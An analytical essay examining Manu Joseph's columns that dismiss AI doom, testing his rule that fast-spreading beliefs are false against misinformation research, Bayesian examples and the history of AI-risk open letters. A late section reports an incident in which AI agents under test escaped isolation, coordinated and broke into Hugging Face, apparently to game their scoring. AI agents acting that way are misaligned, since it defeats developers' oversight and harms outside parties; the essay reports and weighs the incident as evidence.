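# Manu Joseph's columns doubting AI doom

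## Manu Joseph and what he has written about AI

Manu Joseph is an Indian novelist, journalist and screenwriter who writes a column for the business daily Mint. In *Why one should not be afraid of artificial intelligence*, Joseph (2026) wrote that people kept warning him about AI and that he was open to being scared, but somehow was not. He had two fears in mind: that AI will end the world, and that it will bring professional obsolescence, the loss of one's livelihood or standing because a machine does the work just as well.

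An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. An engineered pandemic might be one. Superintelligence means an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI doom is the prediction that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often conflate these terms. For instance, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes existential risk as the idea that a superintelligence could break containment and destroy humanity.

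It helps to distinguish AI risk, the possibility of a catastrophe, from AI doom, the forecast that one will happen. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in twenty does not believe in AI doom, but may still think the risk serious enough to worry about.

Some sceptics see forecasts of AI doom as a version of an old story. *The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech platform, approaches the subject through millenarianism, the expectation that a violent upheaval will bring in a perfect age. Such stories usually begin with people who find the present world badly spoiled, followed by a prophecy of cataclysm. The likeness may help explain why talk of an AI apocalypse grips people, but it has no bearing on what the machines can do.

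### Editor, novelist, columnist

Joseph began as a staff writer at the magazine Society and later edited Open, a current-affairs weekly, until he resigned in January 2014. According to the joke biography on Open's author page, *Manu Joseph*, he went into journalism because it had no "objective-type entrance exam". His columns there included "Sorry, Kashmir Is Happy" and "The Anna Hazare Show", the second about the campaigner whose fasts against corruption drew huge crowds in 2011. He has also written columns for The International New York Times and the Hindustan Times. Ramdev (2023) counted him among India's top writers and journalists in *Manu Joseph*, a profile for the website The Global Indian.

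His first novel, *Serious Men* (2010), is about Ayyan Mani, a Dalit (a member of the castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable) who lives in a Mumbai slum and works as assistant to a Brahmin astronomer at a research institute. Furious at his lot, Mani spreads the lie that his ten-year-old son is a mathematical genius, and it succeeds so well that he loses control of it. Joseph said that Indian novelists writing in English usually took a compassionate view of the poor, which he found "fake and condescending". The book won The Hindu Literary Prize and the PEN Open Book Award, and Netflix released Sudhir Mishra's film of it in 2020. Joseph's next two novels were *The Illicit Happiness of Other People* (2012) and *Miss Laila, Armed and Dangerous* (2017).

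Between books he wrote for the screen, creating *Decoupled*, a Netflix comedy released in December 2021 about a couple who stay in a failing marriage for their daughter's sake. The husband, Arya Iyer, says whatever he thinks. In *Why the Poor Don't Kill Us: The Psychology of Indians* (2025), his first full-length work of non-fiction, he asks why the poor leave the rich in peace in such an unequal country.

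### How he argues

Joseph told Jha, in *Manu Joseph on Decoupled* (2021), that everything he writes has in one way or another been about human behaviour. He described the comedy that interests him as a kind of anthropology. Four years later, in Newslaundry's *Manu Joseph on limits of activism, class mobility, and writing*, he said, "This book deals with motive and psychology." He called that the hardest thing to write about because it leaves a writer open to interpretation.

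When Joseph meets a belief many people share, he tends to ask what sort of person holds it and what it does for them. His remarks on farmer suicides in India are probably the harshest example. Thousands of indebted farmers take their lives every year, and the usual explanation is economic. Joseph has called the epidemic a "successful myth" and "a depression story, not an economics story". He seems to be disputing the cause of the deaths, not that they happen. Calling the myth "successful" treats the wide acceptance of the economic account as an achievement of the story, not as evidence that it is true. But the two explanations are compatible. Debt can bring on depression, so a farmer's depression does not rule out debt as a cause of the suicide.

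Joseph is just as unsentimental about reform. He told Newslaundry that good comes about when the class just below the top loses patience with the one above it and the two fight, not when people who think themselves very good teach others how to behave.

The 2025 book makes a similar kind of argument. *Why the Poor Don't Kill Us*, an admiring review in The Tribune, summarizes the book's answer as managed hope. The system gives the poor a festival wage, a shaky job and the prospect of moving up, and these small benefits keep the peace. Joseph has likewise described higher education as a "false hope" that tames the poor. Here he explains a belief by the interests it serves, and the people who benefit from it need not be the people who hold it. This is more interesting than an insult but harder to support, because he has to explain how the benefit to the rich keeps the belief alive among the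 poor.

Joseph also uses insults. Asked about *Decoupled* and its anti-"woke" hero, he told Bose in *Decoupled writer Manu Joseph on why his protagonist is anti-woke* (2022) that wokeness is an "unremarkable jerk" overcompensating for his own moral mediocrity. He said in the same interview that much of the criticism writers receive is jealousy presented as critique. Both remarks explain opinions by the failings of the people who hold them. Neither helps a reader tell whether a critic is jealous, has found a mistake, or both.

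In that interview, Joseph said something close to his later thinking about AI. He said that what posh Indians take for global culture began as the local habits of some other place, or as "someone's mental illness which has colonised the world" by passing for high-minded ideas. He included himself among the people who fail to notice this and keep falling for it. So by January 2022 he already thought that ideas spread from a few odd minds to many ordinary ones through prestige.

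Joseph also told Bose about an airport where someone in the Airports Authority had stationed a man with four speakers near the departure gates to sing karaoke while the airlines tried to announce their flights. Joseph found it unbearable, but almost everybody else was fine with it, and some enjoyed it. He saw this as the tyranny of the majority and counted himself among the few who do not belong to the herd.

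Joseph applies the same treatment to his own side. He told Bose that objectivity is a personality type, not a standard a writer can strive for. He said it comes from an excess of something nobody has yet named and is not necessarily good to have. If he is right, his calm about AI may also reflect his personality more than it reflects AI. He partly admits this in the 2026 column, which he begins by wondering why he is not scared when everyone around him seems to be.

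### Provocateur or contrarian

The Delhi writer Diya Isha makes the sharpest attack on Joseph's manner in *The sound and fury of Manu Joseph*, an essay in Himal Southasian. She argues that the 2025 book falls short as a diagnosis of liberal India, and the essay's subtitle calls him a "novelist turned provocateur" who has lost his way. Besides the remarks on farmers and education, Isha lists his comment that liberals, intellectuals and activists are all "equally the Taliban", and his dismissal of The Wire, a news website critical of the Hindu nationalist government, as an activist organisation.

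Joseph rejects the milder label of contrarian. Isha says he does so often and with some exasperation. "I work in morally ambiguous zones, so people call me a contrarian," he said at the Times LitFest in 2017. He has also said that he is only "on the side of sanity".

Isha does not believe him. She writes that Indian journalism now sorts everybody into left, right and centre, which leaves the role of outlier vacant, and that nobody has taken it as quickly as Joseph. She suspects that he avoids the word "contrarian" because it would suggest he was trying too hard. She is using Joseph's own method, explaining his opinions by the position they win him. It has the same weakness as when he uses it, since he might enjoy being the outlier and still be right about, say, higher education. Her complaint about the farmers is stronger, because there she can compare his phrase with a yearly death toll.

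Other readers have been kinder. The Tribune called the book "less a polemic than an anatomy" and praised Joseph for refusing to flatter, while noting that he proposes no policy. In the headline of its November 2025 review, Scroll.in called the book essential Joseph, "complete with hits and misses".

His denial has some merit, because a man who opposed every common opinion on reflex would not have told Jha that marriage seems to him innate. He also told Jha that a world destroyed and rebuilt would probably arrive at monogamy again, and at 35% as the pass mark in maths and science. He presented his view of marriage as a challenge to the prevalent belief that marriage is a cultural invention, though the general public would hardly find his view outrageous.

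### Two columns on AI

Joseph has written directly about AI in two Mint columns, published about ten months apart. Both are paywalled, but the digital newsstand Magzter lets anyone read the first two paragraphs of the earlier column and the first three of the later one. The discussion below is based only on those paragraphs.

In the earlier column, *Who would've thought something could replace Google*, published on 28 April 2025, Joseph (2025) wrote favourably about the technology. He reported that he had not googled anything for many weeks because he had moved to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he would have found unthinkable a year before. He wrote that this was the first time in years that a piece of technology had really improved his life.

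Joseph praised ChatGPT because its chat format showed him that a good search query has to be a conversation, with room to go back and ask again. He considered its ability to sound like a person a gimmick, left over from a time when the Turing test still had value. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, had proposed that a machine could count as intelligent if its conversation was indistinguishable from a human's. Joseph thinks that standard, which he says some TV anchors would fail, is obsolete.

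Joseph wrote that AI is not creative and that "people who are impressed by its 'creativity' are those who are not creative." Its attempts at imagination reminded him of charlatans who wing their way through life. He is again explaining an opinion by a defect in the people who hold it, and the claim is hard to test. If an accomplished novelist admired a story written by ChatGPT, Joseph would have to give up the claim or decide that the novelist was not creative. If he always chose the second, no example could count against him. He was also judging the chatbots of spring 2025, and later models are much better.

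On 2 March 2026, Joseph published a column about the fear of AI. According to the line beneath the headline, the fear had become so rampant that admitting to it now seemed "a matter of decorum". That makes professing fear a form of good manners, something people do because those around them expect it. Joseph did not start with his belief that machines cannot create, though it gives him, as a novelist, an obvious reason to feel safe in his job.

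Joseph then complained that he did not know exactly what to be scared of. People used to talk about lethal smart machines, he wrote, and now they say dumb machines can destroy the world. These machines might do it through weapons, as some "tech luminaries" had feared in a petition a few years earlier, or through the havoc AI could cause in daily life.

Joseph treats all of this as one fear, the end of the world, but it covers at least three different claims. The lethal smart machine is the superintelligence of AI doom. A dumb machine with access to weapons could also be an existential risk if the weapons were terrible enough. Havoc in daily life, such as a long failure of banks or power grids, would be miserable, but most versions of it would leave humanity and its future intact. An argument that refutes one of these claims may not refute the other two. Joseph has a fair point that public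 discussion shifts between them.

The fear may not have been as rampant as Joseph thought. Three weeks after his column appeared, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, described the opposite mood. It wrote that a few years earlier existential risk had seemed to be all that anyone in AI wanted to discuss, but then "we moved on" to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. People had collectively "stopped talking about the end of the world". Both accounts are impressions, with no survey behind them. Both could be right if the people telling Joseph to be scared were mostly thinking about their jobs.

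Joseph gives much the same explanation for his calm whichever fear is in question. He attributes his indifference to "a theory about influence", a view of where manias come from and how they spread. According to this theory, anything that spreads "so fast and so deep" cannot be the truth.

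## His claim that true beliefs spread slowly

Joseph bases this rule on a view of human nature. He wrote that people are "excellent conductors of half-truths, lies and delusions". Truth, in his view, spreads among them very slowly, though widely in the end. He therefore distrusts the alarm about AI, which he thinks has spread too fast.

Joseph weakens his rule within a single paragraph. He first says that a fast-spreading belief "cannot be the truth", then that something "deeply true" does not spread very fast, and finally that anything that moves very fast is "suspicious". The first version would let a reader reject a fast-spreading belief without checking it, but the last would not. The word "deeply" also makes the rule harder to test. News of an earthquake is true and travels round the world in minutes, but Joseph could reply that it is not a deep truth.

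He then challenges the reader to think of a truth that spread very quickly in the distant past. He asks for an old example because any current hype may look like a real phenomenon. That is sensible, since nobody yet knows which of today's excitements will hold up and which will turn out to be delusions. But for the same reason, today's alarm cannot count in favour of his rule. The distant past is also an odd place to look, because news seldom travelled faster than a horse or a ship before the telegraph, so few beliefs of any kind spread quickly by modern standards. And a true forecast of human extinction could never pass this test, because nobody would be left to cite it.

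The belief that ChatGPT is useful is a recent counterexample. It spread very fast, and Joseph shared it when he praised the chatbot in April 2025. By then ChatGPT had gained hundreds of millions of users in under two and a half years.

### How much speed should count

Bayes' rule is the standard method in probability theory for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how often the evidence turns up when such claims are true, and how often it turns up when they are false.

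Suppose that 10% of alarming claims about new technology are true. Suppose also that 5% of the true ones spread fast and 10% of the false ones do, which grants Joseph his premise that falsehood is quicker. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works. Out of 1,000 such claims:

| | Spread fast | Spread slowly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| False | 90 | 810 | 900 |
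| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

Of the 95 claims that spread fast, 5 are true, or about 5.3%. Written as a formula:

P(true, given fast) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.095 ≈ 0.053

So learning that a claim spread fast cuts its chance of being true roughly in half, from 10% to 5.3%. Joseph is right that speed is a reason for suspicion. But "cannot be the truth" would follow only if no true claims spread fast, in which case the 5 in the table would be 0.

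Slowness, on the same figures, is hardly a recommendation. Of the 905 slow claims, 95 are true, which is about 10.5%.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who thought half of such claims were true would still put the chance at one in three after learning that a claim had spread fast. Joseph's rule cannot supply that figure, which for AI has to come from knowing something about what the machines can do.

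### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence for Joseph's premise comes from Twitter, now called X. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, and traced their spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They collected about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet. If ten people tweet the same rumour independently, it has ten cascades.

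True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. People were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and follower count of the account that first posted it. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so they did not explain the gap. These findings fit Joseph's remark about human conductors.

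Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason false rumours spread faster. They compared the rumours with a sample of the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that the false rumours were newer to those users than the true ones. False rumours also drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweeting. If it did, speed is a weaker sign of falsehood than it seems, because a true claim that was just as new and shocking might spread just as fast.

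Joseph's phrase was "so fast and so deep", but depth adds little to the case. In this research, depth means the number of retweet steps between the first tweet and the last. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, used the same data to compare true and false cascades of equal size, and almost all the reported differences in shape disappeared. According to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), a true story and a false one that had each reached 100 people would have indistinguishable patterns of spread. The false story was more infectious, meaning that each person who saw it was more likely to pass it on. Over many steps, that alone produces larger and deeper cascades. This refines the 2018 finding but does not undermine Joseph's premise.

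The depth figures are also weak because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who copied whom. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt about 28,000 of the 2018 cascades under different assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 users, less than a fifth of the links found in either the new version or the original appeared in both. That makes it hard to trust the 2018 estimate that truth took 20 times as long as falsehood to get ten steps deep. The sixfold figure is safer because researchers can count the people a cascade has reached by a given time without guessing who copied whom.

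Results from other countries and platforms are more mixed. In Chile, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) traced replies on Twitter and found that false content took 2 hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took 6 hours. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that the true ones got more shares apiece, but Vosoughi and colleagues considered its sample too small and too early to be decisive.

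Most of these figures describe claims that somebody thought worth checking. Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, complained that the press had reported a comparison of fact-checked claims as a contest between truth and fake news. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that fact-checkers never look at the many plain truths people share, such as the news that Emmanuel Macron had won the French presidency. Vosoughi and colleagues also tested 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined. Three students judged what was true, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection program had picked those cascades, so this sample also left out the plain truths.

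The 2018 data also help explain how a truth can spread quickly without appearing to. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. Thousands of people may hear the same news on television and tweet it independently, so the story spreads across the country even though no single chain of retweets grows long.

AI doom is a disputed claim, so the fact-checked rumours are a fairer comparison than election results. The comparison is still imperfect, because a fact-checker can find out whether a politician said something, but nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction.

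The speed is partly due to how X ranks posts, not only to human nature. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system that X made public in 2023 and ran simulations with it. X scored each post by adding up the reactions it was likely to get, with a reply worth 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. A post with a 27% chance of a retweet and no chance of a reply scored the same as one with a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a retweet. Posts that link to unreliable websites get more of their response from quick clicks such as retweets, which can make up for missing replies under this scoring. When Li and Gao changed the rule so that a post needed likely replies or quotations to get a full boost, the unreliable posts lost some exposure.

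That mechanism cannot account for most of the gap in the 2018 study. As DeVerna and colleagues note, the study's data begin in 2006, and Twitter did not make its algorithmic feed the default for all users until 2016. But it does mean that how fast an alarm spreads on social media today depends partly on how the platform ranks posts.

### Truths that spread quickly

Joseph's challenge has several answers in history, including the discovery of X-rays. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895 and sent his paper to colleagues on New Year's Day 1896, with a photograph of the bones in his wife's hand. A Vienna newspaper reported the discovery within the week. By February doctors on both sides of the Atlantic were using the rays to look at broken bones and find bullets. The discovery changed both physics and medicine, so it would be hard to deny that it was a deep truth.

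Seven years later the French physicist René Blondlot announced another new radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of scientists soon reported seeing it too, but it did not exist. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on. Blondlot went on reporting the same results.

Belief in X-rays and belief in N-rays both spread quickly, so a sceptic in 1903 who doubted N-rays for that reason would have had to doubt X-rays too. A better reason to doubt N-rays was that the evidence for them depended on an observer's impression of a faint glow, whereas anyone with the right tube and a photographic plate could make an X-ray picture and show it to a stranger.

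Joseph can cite many true beliefs that spread slowly. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists did not accept the idea until the 1960s. But such cases do not show that beliefs that spread quickly are false.

The early alarm about Covid-19 is a closer parallel to the fear of AI, because it was a warning rather than a discovery. It spread around the world within weeks at the start of 2020, along with many false rumours, and the central warning was right. Joseph might object that this example is too recent, but his stated reason for excluding the present was that nobody can tell hype from reality at the time, and by 2026 it was clear that the pandemic had been real.

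### Whether the fear of AI spread fast

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than the alarm Joseph describes. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

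For most of that time few people cared. One group that did care gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* recounts how a member of this community imagined a future AI that would torture people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said that the idea had given several members nightmares and nervous breakdowns.

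In August 2017, almost nine years before Joseph's column, his own newspaper, Mint, published an article on whether one should fear AI. The article, carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, discussed a quarrel between Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Zuckerberg had criticised talk of AI "doomsday scenarios", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

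So the idea took more than seventy years to reach the general public from Turing's lecture. Joseph says that truth spreads widely, "but very, very slowly", and by that description AI doom looks more like a truth than a delusion. Its slow spread is poor evidence that it is true, since slowness barely changed the odds in the example above. But it means his rule gives him no reason to dismiss the idea itself.

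Joseph can reasonably reply that the idea may be old but the mass alarm is new. Janata Weekly's *AI Isn't Likely to Enslave Humanity* describes anxiety rising sharply after ChatGPT appeared and peaking in May 2023. Wallace-Wells (2024), in *How long will AI's 'slop' era last?*, looked back on that spring as a "season of A.I. doom" that had already given way to different worries. If Joseph is criticizing that alarm and not the theory, his argument about speed applies.

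It applies even better to some writing that appeared shortly before his column. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which drew about 70 million page views within days. UnHerd called the reaction a "social contagion". According to Oman Observer's *How fast can AI change the workplace?*, Shumer compared the arrival of technology that could replace white-collar workers to the early days of Covid-19. The same month Citrini Research issued a scenario in which AI wiped out white-collar work and the stock market fell 38%. It soon became so well known that a friend urged Satyen Bordoloi, a technology writer for the Indian website Sify, to read it. Bordoloi thought it was nonsense.

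These two pieces were about jobs. Fear of extinction peaked in 2023 after decades of obscurity, so the argument about speed applies better to the latest wave of fear that professionals will become obsolete. Even there, the underlying worry is old. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930.

A crowd can also become alarmed quickly because people catch the fear from one another, or profess it because others do, and then the speed is little evidence that the fear is justified. Or they may all have seen the same new thing. ChatGPT let millions of people try a machine that could write and converse, which most had not known was possible. Alarm that follows a public event like that is less suspect than alarm that follows only from other people's alarm. Joseph could answer that they were impressed by the wrong thing, since he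 regards the chatbot's human manner as a gimmick. But he would then have to defend a claim about the machine itself.

Other writers also disagree about how widespread the fear is. In September 2026 an Indian columnist wrote in Business Standard's *No fear of the future* that those who know AI best fear it most "but somehow the rest of us don't". But Fortune has described growing public hostility to AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the magazine that this hostility combined different anxieties, including job loss and distrust of powerful technology companies. If so, much of what Joseph calls one mania may be several smaller fears that arrived at the same time.

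### Events since the column

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board when they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

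The break-in bears most directly on the havoc in daily life that Joseph mentioned. It shows that large numbers of agents can work together in ways their developer did not intend, and attack an outside company's computers. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, so the break-in does not show that they were trying to hurt anyone. A break-in at one company also does not show that AI can cause human extinction.

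We can use Bayes' rule to weigh such an incident against the speed of the alarm. Suppose the incident was three times as likely to happen if the fear of catastrophe is justified as it would be otherwise. The 5.3% from the earlier example would then rise to about 14%. The factor of three is only an illustration, and someone who thinks the incident was equally likely either way should stay at 5.3%. To choose the factor, a person has to look at what the agents did rather than how quickly people became frightened.

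The most relevant new figures on professional obsolescence come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and RAISE US. As Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

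The researchers named AI as a possible cause, but the figures cannot separate its effect from those of other causes, such as higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic. The 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Narayanan doubts that AI is about to eliminate large parts of white-collar work. He compares work to a sandwich whose bun grows while the meat shrinks.

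The report attributed the gap to people employers never hired, not to layoffs. That makes Joseph's calm about his own career easier to defend, since he already has a column and a readership. A graduate looking for a first job in journalism is in a different position, and would learn little about their prospects from how fast the fear spread.

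## Why people voice the fear, and what the signed statements said

Joseph's case against the alarm rests half on its speed and half on a remark about decorum. The remark would make professing fear of AI a little like wearing black to a funeral. Wearing black shows that a guest knows how to behave, but it is weak evidence of how much the guest is grieving, though most people in black may well be sad.

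Decorum explains what people say, so it fits poorly with Joseph's "theory about influence", which concerns what they believe. People with a delusion really believe it. If most people who profess fear are only being polite, the alarm has spread widely but not "so deep". Joseph could combine the two ideas by supposing that a few people acquire the delusion and many others repeat it to fit in, but he would then need a way to tell the two groups apart.

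One way to test whether people voice the fear out of manners is to compare what they say in company with what they report in private. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and published their answers without names. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. An anonymous answer doesn't improve anyone's reputation, so manners cannot explain much of that figure. But the researchers who replied may have been more worried than those who ignored the survey, and they are probably not the people who keep warning Joseph.

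In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The centre wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know of one another and know that everyone else knew too. Someone who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could then speak. If this worked, talk of extinction would grow even if nobody's opinion changed. An outsider would see a sudden fashion and have trouble telling whether people had begun to pretend or had stopped hiding what they thought.

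### The petition Joseph remembered

Joseph dated the weapons petition to "just a few years ago". Technologists have signed several public warnings about AI, in which they asked for very different things.

The closest match on weapons is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, announced it at an AI conference that July. The signers worried about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description. They left out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans pick their targets. Autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so the signers expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and to reach terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons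 "beyond meaningful human control".

The Conversation's *Open letter* reports that more than 1,000 researchers signed the letter at the start, as did Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The number of signatories later passed 34,000.

Such weapons could be fairly dumb, as Joseph remembers. But the signers feared assassinations, ethnic cleansing and an arms race, and did not predict the end of the world. Joseph may have merged the letter with other remarks by its famous signers. The Conversation noted that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had all recently warned of AI's dangers to mankind, although Wozniak thought people would be fine as the robots' pets. Joseph's date is also off, since the letter was more than ten years old when he wrote. A shorter letter about the same weapons, which Musk and over a hundred other founders of robotics and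 AI companies sent to the United Nations in August 2017, is a little closer in date.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, fits the date better but has a different subject. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The organisers explained in their *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

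The pause letter contained both of the fears that Joseph keeps apart. Its signers asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us". The technology critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted the line about such minds in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, among them Musk, Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000.

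The extinction statement, which followed a preamble by the Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It contains no probability, no account of how AI would kill people and no policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about those things to sign. People who believed in AI risk could sign it even if they did not believe in AI doom. According to the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, the signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no executives from Meta.

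In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, and so did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The heads of the three AI companies who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one.

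| Document | About weapons? | About a threat to all humanity? | A few years before March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons letter, 2015 | Yes | No | No |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | Yes | No, five months |

Joseph's description of the petition best fits the 2015 letter, because the most specific detail he gives is weapons. The slip matters because he uses the petition in his account of how the fear has changed. He says people used to worry about smart machines and now worry about dumb ones. The concern in the signed documents shifted in roughly the opposite direction, from fairly simple weapons in 2015 to superintelligence in 2025.

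### Status, marketing and political power

A motive argument is a reason to doubt a claim based on what its speakers gain by making it. Sceptics have accused the people who warn about AI of wanting status, investors or political power.

The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a column about status, is close in spirit to Joseph's work. It criticises a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who tours the world warning about superintelligence. The columnist calls such alarm an "elite boondoggle" that lets a nerdy founder or a failed politician start again as a public intellectual, and says educated audiences enjoy it because the remedies are committees, think tanks and ethics posts, which mean "more jobs for people like them".

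Joseph's charge is milder. The prophets in the Spectator column want very much to stand out, which people who observe decorum try to avoid. He also argued that AI companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a rogue chatbot would destroy their business. That incentive is real but too weak for the danger in question, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, and everyone else would bear the rest of the harm from a catastrophe.

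Some critics accuse the AI companies themselves of using the fear as marketing. Phillips (2026) observed that Ford's chief executive does not launch a pickup truck by talking about how much more lethal it will make the roads. He argued that AI executives can talk that way because investors will pay more for a product that might end the world than for one that makes life a bit easier. Weiss-Blatt had made a similar case in Techdirt in 2023, borrowing the comparison that critics who accused Facebook of swinging elections were unintentionally advertising its power to persuade.

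This explanation fits the extinction statement quite well, since signing it had no downside for a chief executive. It fits the pause letter badly, because a pause would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model. Musk had a different interest, because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month, and a six-month halt for companies ahead of him would have helped him. His foundation had also provided most of the Future of Life Institute's 2021 budget, according to Techdirt.

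Other critics think the motive is political power. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, used the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for insisting that a technology is so dangerous that only a select few may control it. The name comes from the king in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which ends with a benevolent dictatorship saving the world from atomic war. Malik's example was OpenAI, which kept the workings of ChatGPT hidden on the grounds that malicious people could use them to do harm. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, added that debates about a future catastrophe draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

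Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, raised an objection that does not depend on guessing at anyone's motives. They argued that if industry leaders believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. The usual reply is that if a careful company stops, a careless one will take the lead. O'Sullivan regards that as an excuse under which "speed becomes safety". The belief is convenient for executives, but those who held it sincerely would also keep building AI, so their doing so does not prove that the warnings are fake.

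Joseph does not make the marketing charge or the political one in his opening paragraphs. He names no company that profits from the fear, and describes ordinary acquaintances who keep telling him to be scared. He therefore avoids some weak arguments about executives, but his remark about decorum hardly applies to the signers, many of whom raised the alarm before it was polite to do so.

### How much a motive should count

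People can voice the fear sincerely and still have other motives. A law professor who specialises in AI wrote in The Wire that most of the extinction statement's signers were probably sincere, but that more than technical concern lay behind the statement. A self-interested person can also be right, as a fire alarm seller is when he warns that houses burn down.

Bayes' rule shows how far a motive argument can go. Take a 10% chance that the danger is real, and an executive who would warn about it just as readily if it were not. The warning carries no information, so the chance stays at 10%. It does not fall. Now take a researcher who loses money by speaking out. Suppose that such a person would do so 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not:

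P(real, given warning) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.075 = 0.40

All these figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on the exact numbers. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety only if people warn more often when there is no danger than when there is. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) likewise accept in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the executives may be serving themselves, but still consider it dangerous to dismiss them.

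The same test applies to people who deny the danger. Techdirt quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, comparing AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion. Meta was building AI too, and had an interest in keeping regulators calm. That interest is a reason to give his reassurance less weight as testimony, but his technical arguments still need an answer on their merits.

### Hinton, Coxon and Christiano

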